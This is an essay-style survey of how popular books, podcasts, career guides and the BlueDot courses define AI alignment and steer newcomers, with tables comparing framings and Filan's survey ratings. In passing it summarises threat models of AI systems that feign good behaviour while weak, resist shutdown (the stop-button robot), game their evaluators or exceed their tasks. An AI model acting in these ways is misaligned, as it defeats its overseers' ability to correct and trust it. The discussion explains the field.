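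Both the AI fairness community and the community concerned with catastrophic risk praised Christian's *The Alignment Problem*. On the publisher's page, O'Neil says that it "masterfully surveys the 'AI fairness' community", including its limitations. Christian's own page for the book carries endorsements from Stuart Russell and from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk. *Brian Christian on The Ezra Klein Show* (2021), published by CHAI, Russell's centre at Berkeley, quotes the journalist Ezra Klein calling it the best book he had read on AI's "key technical and moral questions". Christian is a CHAI affiliate.

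Publishers choose endorsements, so these are weak evidence of what either community thought overall. Endorsers can also like the book without accepting its main claim. O'Neil praises the account of fairness research, and Russell praises the tour of AI's failures and of attempts to fix them, but neither says that the two communities share a problem. Christian believes that more researchers have moved towards that view than away from it, but this is his impression, and he has a stake in the answer.

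Some reviewers who worried mainly about catastrophe were at first suspicious of the book's attention to present-day systems, but ended up recommending it to beginners. They had some reason to be suspicious. Wiblin pointed out that the book mentions deception only briefly, a handful of times, and it is hard to tell from the text how dangerous Christian thinks advanced AI will be. Christian was clearer in the interview, where he expected gradual progress and thought researchers could align the systems of the day. He still wanted several hundred people working on the more alarming scenarios, at a time when Yudkowsky's institute had 20 or 30 staff.

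Christian also leaves out other topics that matter to both communities. He planned a tenth chapter on how a system should serve many people who want different things, but he ran out of time and space, with the book already about 18 months late. Zeskind notes that he also avoids military uses, apart from a brief mention of killer robots.

The reviews by Zeskind and Grabb also show that many readers of a popular book will never do AI research. Zeskind concludes that military lawyers should be cautious about autonomous weapons, and Grabb concludes that forensic psychiatrists should learn to spot bias in the tools they use. The book may well have influenced their work, but a study of alignment researchers' careers would miss that influence.

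### Joining the subjects by type of risk

Hendrycks's textbook is also broad, but it sorts catastrophic risks by source: malicious use, AI races between companies or countries, accidents in careless organisations, and rogue AIs that escape control. The later chapters draw on safety engineering, the study of complex systems, ethics, game theory and governance.

In this scheme "alignment" is a small part of the chapter on making individual AI systems safe, with headings on deception, power-seeking and techniques for controlling AI. Fairness has its own section three chapters later, under machine ethics, along with wellbeing and economic inequality. The stand-in objectives that Christian treats as central to the alignment problem come under "robustness", next to attacks that trick a model into labelling a cat as guacamole. Hendrycks's students would therefore learn to use the term "proxy gaming"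 for a boat that goes in circles to collect points, which someone who had read only Christian would call misaligned.

The book comes closest to a merged framing in its treatment of everyday failures. In the chapter on individual systems, several topics end with a "tail risk", the rare and extreme version of the problem. For example, the discussion of proxy gaming ends with an AI that games its own evaluators, and the discussion of deception ends with one that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop. So students learn to see present-day failures as early forms of catastrophic ones, rather than as equally important problems.

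Hendrycks says the book leaves out misinformation, breaches of privacy, environmental damage and many other present harms because he considers them "already well-addressed by others". He concentrates instead on large new risks that societies are unprepared for. Whether or not he meant this as career advice, it gives newcomers who want to work where help is scarce a reason to leave the present harms to others. A fairness researcher might reply that a harm can be the subject of many books and still not be fixed.

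The endorsements printed in the book suggest that it first reached people outside fairness research, since none of the three endorsers is mainly known for work in that field. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, recommends it for anyone who wants to mitigate the risks of increasingly powerful AI. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, calls it the most comprehensive case that AI raises catastrophic risks.

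Hendrycks also makes the next step easier to find than Christian does. The contents page of the online edition of *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* links to a course and to a page headed "Take action". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* presents the course as especially useful to people who want to contribute through research or other careers. The course had taught more than 500 students by June 2025, according to Smith's *AI Safety & Society Textbook* (2025). But people who apply for a course have already decided to do something, so their later careers would be weak evidence of the book's influence.

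### Superintelligence as a problem of its own

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is the model for most separated framings. Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest, and mostly writes of the "control problem", which is how people could ensure that such a machine does what they want. He separates this from the familiar difficulty of getting employees and contractors to serve the people who pay them. Bostrom argues roughly as follows:

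1. Machines will probably become more intelligent than people at some point, and might then improve very quickly.
2. The first superintelligent machine could therefore gain such a lead that nobody could stop it.
3. A machine could combine almost any level of intelligence with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not be a benevolent one.
4. Almost any goal gives a machine reason to stay in operation, protect its goal from changes and acquire resources.
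5. A machine that understood this would behave well while it was weak, so good behaviour in tests would prove little.
6. Unless people solve the control problem beforehand, the likely outcome is therefore disaster.

The paperclip machine illustrates the third and fourth steps. Bostrom also describes a machine whose goal is to make people smile, which it might achieve by paralysing their faces into permanent grins.

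Bostrom calls the work that follows from this "philosophy with a deadline", because people need certain answers before the machines arrive. He asks readers to work on the control problem, analyse strategy, and build a community of capable people who take the future seriously, but he does not ask them to work on biased algorithms. He suggests that some researchers now working on timeless questions could leave them to later generations. The book came out only about two years into the deep learning boom, and Bostrom says little about the methods behind today's systems.

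Elon Musk and Bill Gates both recommended the book, which helped make it a bestseller. Critics mostly attacked the early steps of its argument, doubting that such intelligence was near or that a machine could improve itself so suddenly. Gradual progress would weaken the second step, since people could learn from failures along the way. It would weaken the third and fourth less, because they don't depend on speed.

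Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes designing machines around three principles instead of giving them fixed objectives. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behaviour. Russell claims that such a machine would let people switch it off, and gives a worked example.

A robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book a hotel for Harriet. Robbie believes the booking is equally likely to have any value to her between −40 and +60. Booking at once is worth +10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also propose the booking and let Harriet switch Robbie off if she objects. There is a 40% chance that she will, which is worth 0, and a 60% chance that she will let the booking go ahead, which is worth +30 on average. The average value of this option is 0.6 × 30 = +18,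 so Robbie does best by letting her decide. If Robbie already knew the booking's value, it would learn nothing from her decision, and letting her decide would have no advantage. The result also depends on Harriet knowing what is good for her.

Russell connects the problem to present-day AI more closely than Bostrom does. One of his main examples is social media, where software that maximises clicks can learn to change users' tastes so that their clicks become easier to predict. He sees this as a preview of what more capable machines would do with a badly chosen objective. He treats surveillance, autonomous weapons and lost jobs as misuses of AI, in a separate chapter from the problem of control. Wiblin remarked that Russell only touches on how to fit safe machines into a world of competing interests, and more or less leaves that question to a different book.

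A reader persuaded by Russell would help to rebuild AI so that machines are uncertain about their objectives, perhaps with training in economics or psychology as well as computing. The book's sharpest reviewers doubted its premise. David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, doubted in *Nature* that a superhuman machine would ever arrive. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in *The New York Times* that a truly intelligent machine would have the common sense not to pursue an absurd goal. Mitchell's argument looks weaker now that OpenAI's agents have knowingly gone beyond their tasks.

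*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) has the starkest thesis of these books. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky founded, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. They define alignment as getting an AI to want what its makers intended, and they think nobody is close to being able to do this.

The argument starts from the fact that engineers grow a modern AI through training instead of writing its behaviour themselves. Training selects for success and can produce strange drives. Evolution selected our ancestors for reproducing, and gave us a taste for sugar that we now satisfy with sucralose, which has almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI's wants to be at least as far from its training target as ours are from reproduction. They argue that it would not need people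 to get what it wanted, would have better uses for the matter and energy that keep us alive, and would win any conflict. Engineers normally learn from failed attempts, but here the first serious failure would kill them.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares present-day alignment researchers to alchemists and does not urge readers to join them. It calls for an international treaty to halt the development of more powerful AI. Governments would monitor any cluster with more computing power than about eight of the best chips of 2024, forbid research into more efficient methods, and be ready to destroy a rogue data centre by force. The book asks ordinary readers to press their politicians and join lawful protests. This makes its influence hard to measure from records of research careers. A student who gave up a doctorate in alignment to campaign for a treaty would have done what the book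 recommends, but would appear in those records as someone it had failed to interest.

The book became a bestseller and divided reviewers, including some who share the authors' fears. Clara Collier objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the argument relies on a sudden leap in AI's abilities, an assumption the authors hardly defend. If abilities grow in smaller steps, researchers might get more than one chance. A survey taken around a talk Soares gave at Harvard offers some evidence of whether the argument persuades listeners.

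### Books that put present harms first

Other popular authors also separate the problems, but they start with what companies and governments do with AI now, and treat runaway machines as a minor issue or a distraction.

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complain that people use "AI" for very different things. They compare this to having only the word "vehicle" for bicycles, buses and spacecraft, and arguing over whether vehicles are fast. They define AI snake oil as AI that does not and cannot work as its sellers claim. Most of their examples are predictive AI, software that forecasts how a person will behave so that an institution can decide how to treat them.

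Narayanan and Kapoor's central argument is that nobody can predict people's lives very well, with or without AI. In a competition called the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams of researchers tried to predict outcomes such as school grades and eviction from thousands of facts about each of several thousand children. The best models were barely more accurate than a simple formula with four variables. Even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision, as the pneumonia model shows. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that institutions keep buying predictive tools because broken AI appeals to broken institutions. A company swamped by job applications, for example, will be tempted by anything that promises to sort them.

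They are less critical of generative AI, which produces text and images, and think it is useful to many people, though often oversold. They spend a chapter on existential risk but expect the danger to come mainly from people who misuse AI. Aligning one model does little to stop a criminal who has another without safeguards, so they would rather strengthen the defences the criminal would attack, such as computer security. They also suggest partial lotteries for some decisions, because choosing at random can be fairer than relying on a bad forecast. A reader who agreed with them might audit AI vendors' claims, work on regulation or help to reform a hiring process.

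The case against predictive AI has held up well because it rests on how much chance affects people's lives, which better language models don't change. The treatment of runaway AI has held up less well, because its focus on criminals and careless users leaves out dangers like the attack on Hugging Face.

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna are harsher in *The AI Con* (2025). They consider "AI" a marketing term for an assortment of automation, and call chatbots machines for extruding synthetic text. In their account, the con is that companies describe a text generator as if it could think, and employers and officials then use it to justify replacing workers or cutting services, even where it does the job badly. They argue that the public gets worse services, and the people who wrote the training text or labelled the data get little or nothing.

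Bender and Hanna think that warnings of human extinction support the con. They argue that people who promise utopia or warn of catastrophe all tell the public that the products are immensely powerful, and draw attention away from present harms. On this view, alignment research is part of the hype. Bender and Hanna want readers to ask who benefits from a system and what it is really automating, to refuse products they don't need, and to mock inflated claims. They also want stronger regulation and collective action, and point to the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike, which won limits on studios' use of AI.

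Their questions are useful whatever one thinks of the technology, and the harms to workers don't depend on whether a chatbot understands anything. But describing the machines as producers of synthetic text is too narrow, because some systems now act through computers and can do harm such as breaking into a company's servers. A warning can also be true even if it helps a company's sales.

An earlier book, Kate Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021), defines the problem most broadly. SCL's *BOOK REVIEW* (2021) quotes Crawford's description of AI as a "massive industrial formation that includes politics, labor, culture, and capital". Under this definition, even a model that does exactly what its developer intends could be part of the problem. Crawford's remedy is therefore political. Resseguier's *Thinking AI with a hammer* (2021) quotes her call to "challenge the structures of power that AI currently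 reinforces". A newcomer might respond by working for a trade union or a regulator as easily as in a laboratory.

These authors disagree so widely that newcomers who read only one book could easily mistake its boundaries for the field's. A review in The Nation (2026) compares the whole debate to a doctrinal dispute among priests and welcomes *The AI Paradox*, by the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, as a calmer guide. The table shows the boundaries each author draws. Few authors state all four points outright, so some entries are inferences from what a book emphasises.

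| Book | What the problem is | Lead example | Harms left out or given little space | Implied next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian, *The Alignment Problem* | Getting AI systems to capture our values and do what we want | COMPAS; the circling cyclist | Deception, conflicts between groups, military uses | Work on fairness, transparency or safety as one project |
| Hendrycks, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* | Managing catastrophic risks from AI; alignment is one part | Proxy gaming, such as YouTube's watch time | Misinformation, privacy and environmental damage | Take the course, then work on large and neglected risks |
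| Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Controlling a machine far more intelligent than people | The paperclip machine | Bias and other harms of ordinary software | Research on control and strategy before the machines arrive |
| Russell, *Human Compatible* | Machines that pursue fixed and faulty objectives | King Midas; social media that maximises clicks | Politics and conflicting interests, touched on only briefly | Rebuild AI around uncertainty about human preferences |
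| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Nobody can make a superintelligence want what its makers intend | Evolution and the taste for sugar | Nearly all harms short of extinction | Campaign for a treaty that halts development |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI Snake Oil* | AI that can't do what its sellers claim | Software that predicts people's behaviour | Agents that act against everyone's wishes, which they think unlikely | Test vendors' claims, regulate, repair institutions |
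| Bender and Hanna, *The AI Con* | Hype that helps companies to replace workers and degrade services | Chatbots sold as thinking machines | Loss of control, which they dismiss as hype | Question, refuse, organise and regulate |
| Crawford, *Atlas of AI* | An industry that concentrates power | The labour and minerals behind AI | Loss of control to the machines themselves | Challenge the power of those who own AI |

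## How podcasts, videos and career guides present the field

A book can define the scope of alignment once and keep to it, but podcasts and video channels come in instalments. Few people follow all of them, so a newcomer's picture of the field depends on where they start. An interview series defines the field largely through its choice of guests, and each episode usually presents one guest's research agenda. An explainer video focuses on one way an AI system could go wrong.

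### One guest or one mechanism at a time

On AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Daniel Filan asks researchers about their work and how it might reduce the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe. This premise limits which research the podcast covers. The episode list had reached number 49 by February 2026. Most titles pair one researcher with one topic, and none mentions discrimination. The biases in "Learning Human Biases" are errors in human reasoning, which a machine has to allow for when it infers what people want.

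According to CHAI's *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast* (2021), Filan was a doctoral student at CHAI when the podcast began in December 2020, and the first three episodes all featured CHAI researchers. Later episodes have ranged more widely. In August 2025 Filan interviewed Tom Davidson about small groups using AI to seize a country, and contrasted this with the usual worry about misalignment. An AI that helped with a coup might be doing just what its operators wanted, so it would count as aligned under Christiano's definition. In January 2026 Filan and David Rein discussed how to measure the length of the tasks that AI models can complete. A month later Filan interviewed Caspar Oesterheld about game theory between computer programs that can read each other's source code. A newcomer who started with one of these episodes could think the field is about politics, measurement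 or mathematics.

Rob Miles's videos need much less background. In "AI 'Stop Button' Problem", a 2017 video for the channel Computerphile, Miles imagines a robot whose goal is to make tea and which is about to crush a baby on its way to the kitchen. Its owner reaches for the stop button, and the robot fights back because it can't make tea while off. If the designer makes a button press worth as much to the robot as the tea, the robot immediately presses the button itself, because that is quicker than making tea. If a press is worth less, the robot again fights to keep its owner from pressing the button.

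Miles and Filan sometimes cover the same research. In AXRP's fourth episode, Filan interviews Evan Hubinger, who explains and defends *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper he co-wrote. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argues that training can produce a model with its own goal, different from the one its designers intended. For example, a program trained on mazes whose exits are all green might learn to seek green things instead of exits. Miles's 2021 video about the same idea mainly explains how this failure would happen.

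A story that isolates one mechanism is easy to remember, but it leaves out most of the people involved. The stop-button story has one owner and one robot, so the question of whose wishes should count can't come up. In his interview with Wiblin and Harris, Brian Christian similarly criticized theoretical papers that describe a "cartoon relationship" between a human called H and a robot called R. He pointed out that people who used GPT-3 had no such relationship with it, because OpenAI ran the model and could cut them off.

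The 80,000 Hours Podcast covers pressing global problems and what listeners can do about them. It had about 127,000 subscribers after eight years, according to *Changes to the 80k podcast*. Some of its guests have also appeared on AXRP, where they were asked different things. AXRP's episode with Neel Nanda is called "Mechanistic Interpretability". On the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, Wiblin and Rodriguez introduce Nanda as someone who leads a Google DeepMind team at 26 and has mentored 50 junior researchers, seven of whom now work at major AI companies. Paul Christiano has also been on both shows. His AXRP episode is about existential risk, while the 80,000 Hours one also covers how people could protect themselves financially if AI took their jobs. Someone choosing a career might learn more from the 80,000 Hours interviews, but they could attract that person to a successful guest's path as much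 as to the problem the guest works on.

### How one host handled Christian's book

Wiblin's 2021 interview with Christian shows how much a host can change an account that merges safety and fairness. Wiblin said near the start that there wasn't time to cover all of Christian's book, so he began about a third of the way in, with "Agency", skipping the part about biased parole tools, hiring software and language models. They spent an hour and a half on the rest of the book before turning to Christian's own opinions.

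The show notes advertise ten "Hollywood-worthy" stories from the episode, none of which is about discrimination. They include the cyclist that rode in circles, the creatures that starved in their trees, and a curious AI agent that stopped exploring a maze because it found a television.

Christian returned to fairness more than once. He said that work on fairness and long-term safety inform each other more than people realise, and later remarked that he and Wiblin had skipped the first third of the book. Wiblin replied that 80,000 Hours had prepared questions about it but dropped them for lack of time, and that listeners probably knew those subjects from the news. That was a reasonable guess about regular listeners, but 80,000 Hours' *Four* later reused the interview in a series on ten global problems, where Christian's job was to "introduce the problem" to people who might not have been following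 the news about biased algorithms.

When Christian mentioned the skipped chapters, he also explained why they open the book. He called the first third "an on-ramp" for people who had never thought seriously about AI safety. He expected that reading about someone jailed because a program had learned from the wrong data would help them imagine "that sort of thing but worse". He also included bias because he believed that present and future problems were technically related. Still, an introduction that combines the two can use present harms partly to prepare readers for future ones, and a host whose audience already worries about the future may then see little need to discuss present harms.

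Other hosts presented the book differently. The timestamps for Brain Inspired's *BI 098 Brian Christian* (2021) list the growth of work on AI ethics first, about four minutes in, followed by an overview of the alignment problem. Superset's *AI Alignment with Brian Christian of 'The Alignment Problem'* (2023) describes the book as about ethical issues, biases and unintended outcomes. Listeners to these three podcasts could come away with different ideas of the book's subject.

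Wiblin asked what young people should work on, which the others may not have done. Christian hoped the book would be a "signal flare" for undergraduates and even school students, but didn't steer them to a particular agenda. He suggested, for example, that someone could study computer science, then take a law degree and work on regulation.

### What the 80,000 Hours career review tells readers to do

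The 80,000 Hours career review argues that the worst risks come largely from AI systems that could be misaligned, meaning that they would "aim to do things that we don't want them to do". The alignment problem is how to prevent this by technical means. The review distinguishes alignment from safety research, which is broader because it also covers misuse, and recommends safety research as a way to avert catastrophe.

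The review lists these approaches, along with some plans that combine several of them:

- **Learning from human feedback:** finding ways for people to guide AI systems that still work as the systems become more capable.
- **Threat modelling:** testing models for dangerous abilities, or deliberately producing examples of misalignment to study.
- **Control:** preventing an AI from doing harm even if it is unsafe.
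- **Interpretability:** working out why systems do what they do.
- **Preventing misuse:** training models so that they are hard to use for dangerous purposes.
- **Robustness:** making sure a model behaves as well on unfamiliar inputs as on familiar ones.
- **Cooperative AI:** stopping systems that seem safe individually from causing harm when they interact.

Fairness is not on the list, but the review says that plenty of relevant work, particularly in universities, isn't labelled as safety or aimed at existential risk. By this account, a doctoral student studying why a lending model rejects people might be doing useful safety research if the method also worked on more dangerous systems, though the injustice to borrowers would not be the reason it counted.

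Readers who follow the review in order will reach these distinctions late. The first step is to try programming, perhaps by writing a short Python program that reminds you to take a break every two hours. The next steps are mathematics, machine learning and, last among the basics, AI safety, though some engineering jobs require little knowledge of it. People who already have the skills can skip ahead. The review quotes Google DeepMind's rough test for research engineers, which is whether they could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours.

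So the review probably affects which problems people choose more by matching their skills to jobs than by defining alignment. It also says that researchers disagree strongly about which approaches will work, and advises newcomers to be uncertain about their own agenda too. But the approaches it leaves open are all ways to prevent catastrophe, and its recommended podcast episodes have the same focus. Their titles mention scheming, AI takeover and superintelligence, and the interview with Christian is not among them. This fits the direction of 80,000 Hours as a whole, which reports in a review of 2023 to mid-2025 that it narrowed its main focus to the transition to AGI, roughly meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

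### Filan's survey of alignment resources

In June and July 2022 Filan surveyed people about 24 alignment resources, including books, courses, podcasts and research agendas, to find out how useful the podcast AXRP was. Filan asked many other people to promote the survey so that respondents wouldn't realise who was behind it and flatter the podcast. The Centre for Effective Altruism helped design and publicise the survey.

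Respondents ticked each resource they had spent more than 30 minutes on and rated its usefulness from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). They also rated how likely they were to recommend it to a friend new to the field, and to someone paid to do alignment research, from 0 (a chance of up to 20%) to 4 (at least 80%).

The survey collected 139 entries with information about the respondent but only 99 with usable ratings, partly because pressing the "back" button and changing an answer spoiled the data. Of the respondents, 68 were trying to move into a technical alignment career and 30 were paid to do technical alignment research. The table lists these groups as newcomers and paid researchers, with average ratings and standard errors. Filan published only the top scores for some questions, so some values in the table are upper limits.

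| Question | AXRP | 80,000 Hours Podcast | Miles's videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, all respondents | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 2.6 ± 0.1 | 2.7 ± 0.1 |
| Usefulness, newcomers | 2.6 ± 0.2 | 2.7 ± 0.2 | 2.7 or lower |
| Usefulness, paid researchers | 2.8 ± 0.3 | 2.5 or lower | 2.8 ± 0.5 |
| Paid researchers would recommend to peers | 3.3 ± 0.2 | 2.4 or lower | 2.6 ± 0.5 |
| Paid researchers would recommend to newcomers | 1.9 ± 0.4 | 3.1 ± 0.3 | 3.4 ± 0.3 |
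| Newcomers would recommend to newcomers | 2.4 ± 0.3 | 2.6 or lower | 3.4 ± 0.2 |

Filan concluded that paid researchers rated AXRP highly and other groups less so, while everyone rated Miles's videos highly. The claim about AXRP is better supported by recommendations than by usefulness ratings. Paid researchers rated AXRP only 0.2 points more useful than newcomers did, a difference that could easily be chance, but they were far more likely to recommend it to one another than to a beginner. Filan was disappointed, having hoped AXRP would help people navigate research they hadn't read widely about.

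The groups were also small. About eight paid researchers and 14 newcomers rated AXRP. Across all respondents, about 23 people rated AXRP, 48 rated Miles and 64 rated the 80,000 Hours Podcast. These counts come from dividing Filan's "total usefulness" scores by the average ratings, since he calculated each total by multiplying the average by the number of people who gave a rating. Among paid researchers, for example, AXRP's total was 22 and its average was 2.8, which gives about eight raters.

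Respondents found live contact more useful than any of these. AI Safety Camp, where newcomers work on research projects, averaged 3.4 for usefulness among all respondents, conversations with researchers 3.1, and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course 3.0. Paid researchers also recommended the course to newcomers more highly than anything else, at 3.7. Christian's *The Alignment Problem* came third in their recommendations, at 3.2, ahead of every other book on the list, including *Superintelligence*. At least in this small sample, people paid to work on alignment were willing to recommend to beginners a book that gives a third of its space to fairness and related problems.

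### Audience figures since the survey

Filan's results describe the field before ChatGPT, and the audience has changed a lot since. 80,000 Hours started making documentary-style videos in 2025. By the end of that year, people had spent 1.4 million hours watching the first one, about a forecast called *AI 2027*. But 80,000 Hours had no good data on who was watching or whether the videos changed what viewers did. Its staff guessed that an hour of viewing was worth between 1/300 and 1/3 as much as an hour spent reading its website.

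In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) tried to compare AI safety channels by cost, much as GiveWell does for charities. They estimated that people had watched Miles's channel for 31.6 million minutes in about ten years. The *AI 2027* video alone passed that total within months, with 1.4 million hours (84 million minutes) of watch time.

Abramovitch also asked roughly 50 people which AI safety YouTubers they watched or liked best. Everyone named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety at least partly because of his videos. This is some evidence that the videos recruit people, but none of the three reported that Miles had influenced which safety problem they chose. Abramovitch then gave Miles's audience a higher quality score because of these conversations, so the score isn't separate evidence of influence. Another video-maker commented that people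 may think of Miles first simply because he started first, and disputed several of the viewing figures. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* objects to using viewing time as a measure if the aim is to get people to act.

### Useful for what?

Usefulness ratings are also a poor measure of how much a podcast steers what its listeners work on. Someone who had already settled on interpretability could give an AXRP episode about it a 4 because it helped with a project they would have done anyway. Another listener might find an interview on abstract mathematics almost useless, give it a 1, and decide to do experiments instead. Only the lower-rated interview would have changed what its listener worked on.

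Filan's survey also asked only people who had already spent time on a resource, and those who expected to dislike it would mostly have stayed away. Recruiting through a popular channel can also distort a sample. Someone who had worked on a different survey, run by AI Safety Support, estimated in a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* that half of that survey's respondents came from Miles's audience. Such a survey would make Miles look important even if his viewers were no more likely than anyone else to enter the field.

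*The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that in 2020 and 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed a few hundred people who were working on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. It asked each person to name the four most important influences on their career, without giving them a list. This is better than offering a list because respondents could name any influence, including a partner or a podcast. But the question was about careers as a whole, and it went to people who had entered the field or were close to it. To detect whether podcasts or videos steer people toward particular problems, a survey would also have to record which problem each person planned to work on before they first listened or watched.

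## What starter courses teach and leave out

AGI Safety Fundamentals was the course that paid researchers in Filan's survey recommended most highly to newcomers. It has more opportunity than a podcast to steer them, because participants follow its reading list for weeks and are then asked what they plan to do next.

The course began at Effective Altruism Cambridge. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, designed the curriculum, and Dewi Erwan ran the programme. When Ngo posted *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application*, the latest round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators. BlueDot Impact took over for the round that started in February 2023, as *Applications open for AGI safety fundamentals alignment* announced. BlueDot rewrote the course in 2024 and now offers a different one, Technical AI Safety. Other groups borrow the material. TAISI, an AI safety group in Toronto, describes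 its readings as almost a copy of BlueDot's alignment curriculum, so a topic that BlueDot drops can also disappear from other groups' courses.

### One syllabus in four versions

In the late-2022 version of Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, participants prepared for about two hours a week and then met for an hour and a half in groups of four to six. The first half of the course explained why people worry about advanced AI, and the second half covered technical proposals. The units have changed as follows:

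- Late 2022, Ngo: artificial general intelligence; goals and misalignment; threat models and types of solutions; learning from humans; decomposing tasks for better supervision; interpretability; and a last week split between agent foundations, governance and careers.
- 2023, BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment (2023)*: artificial general intelligence; reward misspecification and instrumental convergence; goal misgeneralisation; task decomposition for scalable oversight; adversarial techniques for scalable oversight; interpretability; governance; agent foundations; careers and projects.
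- From June 2024, BlueDot Impact: AI and the years ahead; what is AI alignment?; reinforcement learning from human (or AI) feedback; scalable oversight; robustness, unlearning and control; mechanistic interpretability; technical governance; contributing to AI safety. Four project units followed.
- Now, BlueDot Impact: the technical challenge with AI; training safer models; detecting danger; understanding AI; minimising harm; start contributing.

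Several of these titles are technical names for failures that the popular books and videos also describe. The boat that circled for points illustrates reward misspecification, the maze program that learned to seek green things illustrates goal misgeneralisation, and the paperclip machine's resistance to being switched off illustrates instrumental convergence. Unlearning means removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model.

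The table counts units by topic. Each unit is worth one point, whatever its length, and a unit with several topics splits its point equally between them. Where participants had to choose between two units, each is worth half a point. Project weeks and optional introductions to machine learning don't count.

| Topic | Ngo, late 2022 | BlueDot, 2023 | BlueDot, from June 2024 | BlueDot, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
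| Why advanced AI could be dangerous | 3 (43%) | 3 (38%) | 2 (25%) | 1 (17%) |
| Training and overseeing models | 2 (29%) | 2 (25%) | 2 (25%) | 1 (17%) |
| Interpretability | 1 (14%) | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) | 1 (17%) |
| Testing, robustness and control | 0 | 0 | 1 (13%) | 2 (33%) |
| Governance | ⅓ (5%) | ½ (6%) | 1 (13%) | 0 |
| Agent foundations | ⅓ (5%) | ½ (6%) | 0 | 0 |
| Careers and next steps | ⅓ (5%) | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) | 1 (17%) |
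| Fairness | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total units | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Reading time would be a finer measure, but BlueDot's newer figures include exercises and the older ones don't.

One of the six units in BlueDot's technical course now covers the case for worrying about AI, down from three of seven. BlueDot is still interested in that case, and strongly recommends that people take its AGI Strategy course first. It also teaches governance separately. But someone who goes straight to the technical course now spends most of it on methods.

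Core reading on scalable oversight has shrunk by more than the number of units shows. Ngo wrote that the most prominent directions in technical safety research involved breaking complex tasks into simpler ones that people can evaluate, and gave this topic 110 minutes of core reading. One project trained a model to summarise whole books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, so that a person could check a step without reading the book. Another had two AIs debate a question in front of a human judge. The 2023 course had two units on the subject. In the current course, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2* covers it in one of three core readings that together take 25 minutes, and the material on debate is optional.

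Coverage of interpretability has been much steadier, with 1.5 to 2 hours of core reading in every version. BlueDot includes critics as well as enthusiasts. The 2024 unit's core readings included "Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability", and the current unit has "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability".

Testing and control became more prominent because BlueDot Impact redesigned its courses in 2025. The previous December, OpenAI had announced its o3 model, whose results in coding, mathematics and reasoning surprised even experts. BlueDot Impact (2025) says its staff decided their courses weren't comprehensive enough for what was coming, interviewed more than 50 people in AI safety, and settled on "defence in depth". The idea comes from fields such as nuclear power, where reactors have several independent safeguards because any one may fail. BlueDot's five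 layers are preventing the training of dangerous models, detecting what models can do, constraining them, helping society withstand attacks, and adapting to a world with AGI. The Technical AI Safety course mainly serves the second and third layers.

BlueDot's courses have each become more specialised, but together they cover more. BlueDot now wants to train treaty negotiators, biosecurity experts and economists as well as researchers. Its examples of work for the last layer include economic reform but not discrimination.

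### How agent foundations left the course

Agent foundations is mathematical research on what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. A capable AI would be part of the world it was trying to predict, unlike a chess program, which sits outside the board it reasons about. The AI therefore couldn't hold a complete model of that world, and it might have to reason about its own copies or successors. Agent foundations also studies how to assign a probability to a mathematical statement that nobody has had time to prove.

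Ngo gave the subject about 25 minutes of reading in the course's last week, and noted that researchers disagree about how relevant it is to systems based on deep learning. In 2023 the subject had its own unit, with 100 minutes of reading. But *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, a participant's notes, lists that unit as the alternative to a default week on governance, so people could finish the course without it. The course had dropped the subject by March 2024. BlueDot Impact's *Template Session Plan* (2024) for that round goes from interpretability to technical governance and then to careers.

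BlueDot Impact has published only a general explanation for what its alignment course leaves out. In "Not Covered: October 2024 Alignment", it says that an eight-week part-time course can't cover everything, and briefly introduces seven omitted areas. One is shard theory, the idea that a trained AI has many context-dependent drives instead of one goal, much as hunger can make a person stop work for lunch. Another is developmental interpretability, which studies how a model's structure changes during training, whereas mechanistic interpretability mostly examines the finished model. The list also includes inverse reinforcement learning, the method of inferring goals from behaviour. It has a large place in Christian's book, but a newcomer who hoped to work on it after reading the book would not have been taught it in the course.

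The post describes agent foundations as "in some ways" the basic science of alignment, and says nobody knows whether future AI will use today's technology. BlueDot probably dropped the subject because it didn't suit a course about what the post calls "fairly empirical" research on existing systems, not because it thought the subject worthless. A beginner can test a language model in a four-week project, but will struggle to add anything to the theory of ideal reasoning in that time.

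Two of the seven areas have since returned, each as a single core reading. BlueDot's current first unit includes a reading on the risks of many AI systems interacting, and its interpretability unit includes one on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned to study them. Researchers can work on both areas with existing models. Agent foundations still has no unit.

### How BlueDot chose the readings

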